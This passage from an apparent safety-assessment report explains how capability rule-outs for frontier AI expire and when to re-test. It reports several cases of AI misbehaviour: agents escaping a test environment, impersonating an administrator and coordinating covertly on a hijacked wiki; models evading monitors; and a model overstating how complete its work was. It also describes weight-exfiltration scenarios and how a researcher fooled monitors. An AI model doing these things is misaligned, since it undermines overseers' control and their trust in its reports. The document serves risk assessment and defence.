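METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The threshold measures how fast research is moving, whereas a catastrophe would require much else to go wrong. Suppose there was a 40% chance that the models had crossed the threshold, a 1% chance of catastrophe from them if they had, and a 0.1% chance if they had not. The total risk would be (0.4 × 1%) + (0.6 × 0.1%) = 0.46%. Proof that they had crossed it would roughly double that estimate, to 1%. An early warning has to come while the risk is still low, so that there is time to act.

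Later evidence changed the first judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, reported that most of the team thought Anthropic was by then improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company wrote that it did not think this model had met the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

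Outsiders can't check either judgement properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster, and Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models.

### What the finding did to the larger scenario

Some readers of METR's assessment were interested in a bigger scenario, an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research completely and progress then accelerates until it produces superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links:

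1. More capable AI has to provide more research labour.
2. More labour has to increase the total research effort, even if the amount of computing power for experiments stays the same.
3. More effort has to make AI more capable.

Davidson thought the evidence for the first link had become much stronger, but it only slightly changed his view of the second. A doubled pace refutes the claim that a shortage of computing power would block any large speed-up, but the shortage could still limit progress later. He concluded that an intelligence explosion had become moderately more likely but was still "far from inevitable".

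Mowshowitz read the same assessment and barely changed his mind. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he had already expected an acceleration of about this size and was surprised that so many others had not. He cites one researcher who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. His reaction fits the formula P(S)/P(C), since a person who was nearly sure of the component learns little from its discovery. That person may also have been more worried than everyone else to begin with.

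### When a component becomes a headline

People often take a report that a component is present to mean that the threat is under way. The press described several incidents in 2026 as AI agents "going rogue". Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, objects that the phrase attracts clicks and obscures what happened. In one incident, OpenAI agents got out of their test environment and took over an old German-language wiki. They imitated an administrator's username by replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

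Escaping containment, impersonating a person and coordinating with other agents are all components of loss-of-control scenarios, and the incident is good evidence that these models could do all three. As Moody describes it, the agents used the wiki as a message board to work together on solving tasks. "Going rogue" suggests something further, that they had thrown off human control to pursue their own aims. The incident still did a small amount of harm, since the takeover was unauthorised and OpenAI seems to have known about it for months before disclosing it. It should also raise estimates of how likely a larger harm is.

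A number can mislead in the same way if readers apply it to the wrong quantity. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Brinsa warns that this does not mean the models are improving 12 times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how the figure might fit with a doubled pace of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they might have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' labour and computing power matter equally for finding them, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, which raises the requirement to roughly ten times. Cotra stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests why a large speedup in one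 input can produce a much smaller speedup in the result.

### What to do next

The first step after a positive result is to check it, especially if it was surprising. Suppose a test detects the component in 90% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. If the component was 5% likely beforehand, a positive result makes it only about 49% likely. The probability of the scenario from the earlier example then rises from 1% to 9.7%, instead of the 20% it would reach if the component were certainly present. A second positive result from an independent test would raise it to 18.9%. If the component was 80% likely beforehand, the first positive result makes its presence almost certain, and a second test adds very little.

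An independent test needs new tasks, since a model that has memorised the answers would pass the old ones again. Testers can also redo the analysis under other assumptions. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was that progress at Anthropic had accelerated by a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Developers should scrutinise reassuring results just as closely as alarming ones, because rechecking only the alarming ones would leave every false reassurance uncorrected.

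If the result holds up, the next step is to test the other components in the same minimal cut set. In the 30-day scenario, suppose testers confirm that a copy of the weights could get out, which raises the probability from 6.2% to 31%. They should then test whether a copy could stay in operation, because every route also requires that. If it could not, the scenario is ruled out despite the first finding. If it could, the probability rises to 62%, and only computing power remains. A single source of computing power would complete a cut set, and the tree would then give a probability of 100%. That figure assumes the tree includes every requirement, but it may have left one out, such as a model or person inclined to attempt any of this.

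The developer has to choose between studying the whole scenario and relying on safeguards. A realistic end-to-end trial, like Palisade's replication experiment, can reveal a requirement that no list of components included. It can also move the verdict from "not ruled out" to "shown to be dangerous". If such a trial is too risky or expensive, the developer can assume that the model is capable and make a control argument instead, as Anthropic did for Opus 4. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that its protections against misuse meet the stricter standard, so the case doesn't depend on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

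Safeguards also need to be tested. In a June progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model and trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. That conclusion depends on another necessity claim, that models have to do their planning where the monitors can see it.

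A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. During those months, the company's case for its models relied partly on an incomplete protection.

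## Deciding when a negative result has expired

A rule-out can be correct when the test is run and false a few months later. In December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier AI changes the risks for every organisation. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, however sound it was when written.

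Each negative result applies to one system, in one setting, for one period. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming asked for a stated period of validity. A new model may have the component that the old one lacked. The old model may acquire it through better tools or prompts, more computing time per task, or fine-tuning by users. Wider access can remove an obstacle that was part of the original setting.

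A new substitute is easier to overlook because the developer's own model stays the same. Suppose a developer ruled out the 30-day scenario after showing that its model could not copy its own weights and that no thief was skilled enough to steal them. If another company then releases a model that is good at breaking into networks, a less skilled thief could use that model to steal the developer's weights.

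A change in the setting can also keep a negative result valid. Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities depends on the oversight they would have to evade. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as the earlier Mythos Preview on LinuxArena, one of its tests of covert ability. Anthropic kept the claim partly because it had moved to a stronger monitoring model, so the claim now depends on that monitor staying in place. Mythos 5.1 evaded the new monitor in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it, while Mythos Preview had evaded the old one in 15%.

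### Gains after training

Developers and users can improve a finished model without repeating its initial training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such gains by how much extra training would have had the same effect. If training a model took C units of computing power, and matching its improved score by training alone would take C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much computing power, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

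Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. GPT-4's training used an estimated $50 million of computing power, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Far more people can therefore afford to improve a leading model than to train one.

Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains also applied to only one kind of task. Tests now routinely include techniques that were new in 2023, such as asking a model to reason step by step, so we can't use the old figures to estimate how much improvement remains.

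AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a later snapshot of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. In a similar exercise, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (units of text that models process) and found that performance would probably improve further with more. Recent models benefited most from larger allowances, so a test with a small fixed allowance understates the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones.

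A negative result should last longer when it is based on weaknesses that users can't easily fix with better prompts. In September, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not cross its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It cited a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreported research findings and badly calibrated technical estimates. Better prompts and scaffolding reduced these faults somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained despite persistent effort.

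### When the weights are public

When a rule-out expires, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies or see how people are modifying them, so its safety argument has to allow for every improvement anyone makes to the model for as long as people use it.

Suppose a finished model can handle tasks a quarter as long as the dangerous level, and new techniques double that length every year. The negative result then expires after two years. The developer of a closed model can check after one year and restrict access if progress has been faster than expected, whereas a developer that has already published the model can run the same check but do little to restrict access.

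Published models also weaken rule-outs for other systems, because anyone can use a published model instead. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a safety argument assumes attackers can't get a skill because only closed models have it, that assumption may fail within half a year.

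### Safety margins and alert thresholds

A safety margin is the gap between a model's measured ability and the level at which the component would count as present. It allows for test errors and later improvements to the same model. Davidson and colleagues suggested a similar "safety buffer", in which protections take effect below the capability level considered hazardous.

An alert threshold also allows for models that don't exist yet. It is low enough that if the best current model scores below it, models built before the next test should not cross the real threshold. Reaching the alert threshold does not show that a model is dangerous, but it means the developer can't wait for the next scheduled test.

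If ability doubles every d months and the next test is t months away, the alert threshold A for a real threshold R is:

A = R / 2^(t/d)

AISI estimates how long each cyber task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and METR's results for software tasks implied 4.2 months.

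Suppose a threat scenario requires a model that can do eight-hour cyber tasks with 80% reliability, and the developer tests every six months. The last column assumes that, after a model's release, users could double the length of the tasks it can handle.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Alert threshold | Allowing for gains after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 4.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
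| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 3.3 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 4.2 months | 2.7 times | 3.0 hours | 1.5 hours |

An outdated doubling time can lead a developer to set the alert too high. A developer using the 8-month estimate would set it at 4.8 hours. If the true doubling time was 4.7 months, a model just below the alert could have a successor at 11.5 hours before the next test.

Sudden jumps are a bigger problem. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could do 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or about five doublings, which would take 23 months at the February rate. But Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The comparison may exaggerate the jump, because there were only six tasks and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time. Still,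 AISI found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its earlier trends.

The developer would have to set the alert for an eight-hour threshold at 16 minutes to allow for another thirtyfold rise in six months. Nearly every leading model would trigger that alert, so more frequent testing, including tests of unfinished models during training, is a better response to jumps of that size.

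AISI's figures are more useful for estimating how fast models are improving than how capable they are. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold so that results would be comparable over time, and it warns that this understates what the models can do. A developer can use AISI's doubling time, but it should measure its own model's capability with the best elicitation available.

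### Tests that models have outgrown

Once a model passes the hardest available task, the test can no longer show what the model can't do. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert an estimated 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all the long tasks, so AISI could not tell how much longer a task would have to be before the model became unreliable. GPT-5.5 failed one long task under the token limit, then solved it on every attempt without the limit. With no limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

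Saturated tests can also hide the difference between a small advance and a large one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that large gaps between models became visible only after researchers released harder benchmarks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

The natural remedy is to write harder tests, but models may soon beat them. AISI announced in May that it was developing some. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. A developer without a hard enough test has to treat the component as not ruled out, or find other evidence that the model lacks it.

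### METR's evaluations of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

METR faced this problem with Claude Mythos 5 in June. It judged, from the trend and a little information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR added that a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information from the company.

METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, relying primarily on trends and company information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models for similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual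 reasoning, and METR again concluded that it probably could not automate projects lasting several weeks.

The below-expert results are the strongest part of this evidence, because models had not yet mastered those tests. They count against full automation only if it requires the kind of judgement the tests measure. METR tentatively thought that it does, because real research often gives slower and more expensive feedback than a test. A company that could afford a great many experiments might replace some of that judgement with trial and error.

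A company can learn things from long use of its model that short outside tests miss. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their own work and found that it often stated guesses as facts and exaggerated how complete its work was. Anthropic gave this experience more weight than anything else in its decision. Anthropic had stopped running its automated tests of AI research skill because recent models had exceeded the best human scores on many of them.

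Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, and it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR's confidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities also rests partly on a source it could not disclose, so readers can't check some of the evidence that matters most for ruling out a threat.

The trend is weaker support because it describes a typical new model, and a rule-out has to allow for an unusual one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 roughly on the line its models had followed since Mythos Preview. But Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a one-time jump that moved the whole line upward. Anyone who judged Mythos Preview by the earlier trend would have underestimated it.

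Anthropic supplied one benchmark that could show its argument is wrong. In CoBench, a model looks for the causes of technical problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. The company thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, which makes a vague necessary condition testable. The test is imperfect, since Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 even though Anthropic had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this work.

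*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, credits Anthropic with acting responsibly so far but warns against accepting the same approach from developers who are looking for a reason to go ahead, and concludes that the approach can't be a good basis for robust regulation. That conclusion is fair, because the evidence made it reasonable to think that Mythos 5.1 could not yet automate research but did not establish a margin that would last until the next model.

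Greater access does not fully solve the problem. METR examined Anthropic's research in October and reported in its published assessment that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In November, about ten weeks after the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research. By then the evaluation was no longer a safe guide to the company's research as a whole.

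Publication adds another delay. METR (2026) made its observations about Mythos 5.2 by September 23 and published them on November 9, after completing a fuller assessment of Anthropic. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### A model of testing that falls behind

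A theoretical model from late 2024 shows how a gap in testing can delay the discovery of a dangerous capability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* places danger on a single scale and gives the tests at each level a detection rate, r. If r is constant, the chance that tests have missed a crossing of threshold y* by the time a system reaches level y is:

e^(−r(y − y*))

In the paper's illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one level per period. With a detection rate of 2, the tests detect the crossing after half a period on average. With a rate of 0.5, if they detect it, the average delay is about 1.5 periods, and the chance of missing it altogether is e^(−2.5), or 8%.

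If nobody builds good tests for levels above 6 and the rate there falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance of missing the crossing rises to e^(−0.9), or about 41%. If the threshold is well inside the poorly tested range, the chance exceeds 80%. A lower threshold gives the tests more opportunities to detect the crossing.

These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that tests never raise false alarms. It also puts all danger on one scale, although one AI system can be better than another at hacking and worse at replicating. But saturation has much the same effect as the missing tests in this example. The paper argues that competition makes gaps in testing more likely, because developers rushing to release models spend less time testing them. It recommends dividing the testing budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers, since concentrating on either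 can leave people unprepared.

### Capabilities that developers want

A rule-out is especially short-lived when developers are trying to build the missing component. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* observes that training disproportionately favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. Customers pay for coding ability, which is also a component of most cyber scenarios. A developer can therefore undermine its own inability argument by improving its product.

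Before a safety case relies on a model lacking an ability, the people writing it should ask their colleagues which abilities the next round of training is meant to improve. If the missing ability is among them, the negative result should expire when that training ends. Abilities that are harder to check, such as research judgement, may improve more slowly, but tests for them also take longer and depend more on opinion, so testers may notice a change late.

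### When to test again

CSIS recommends recurring evaluations and a reassessment after any material change in a model's performance. For a rule-out, the following events should prompt a review without waiting for the next scheduled test:

- **A new model or snapshot.** Repeat the tests for the missing component, even if the name of the product has not changed.
- **A better tool, prompt or scaffold.** Test the model with it, starting with the tasks it came closest to passing.
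- **Cheaper or longer runs.** Raise the limits if attackers could now afford much more computing time than the testers allowed.
- **Fine-tuning or publication of the weights.** Test a fine-tuned version before granting this access.
- **Wider access or weaker safeguards.** Check whether the original result depended on a restriction or monitor that is no longer there.
- **A new substitute.** Search again for routes that avoid the component, including routes that use another company's model.
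- **An alert, or faster progress than expected.** Recalculate the alert threshold and bring the next test forward.
- **A saturated test.** Stop using it to show inability, and treat the scenario as not ruled out until other evidence is available.
- **An incident or outside result that the tests failed to predict.** Recheck every rule-out that relied on the same test set-up.
- **The end of the stated period.** Renew the argument with current evidence or withdraw it.
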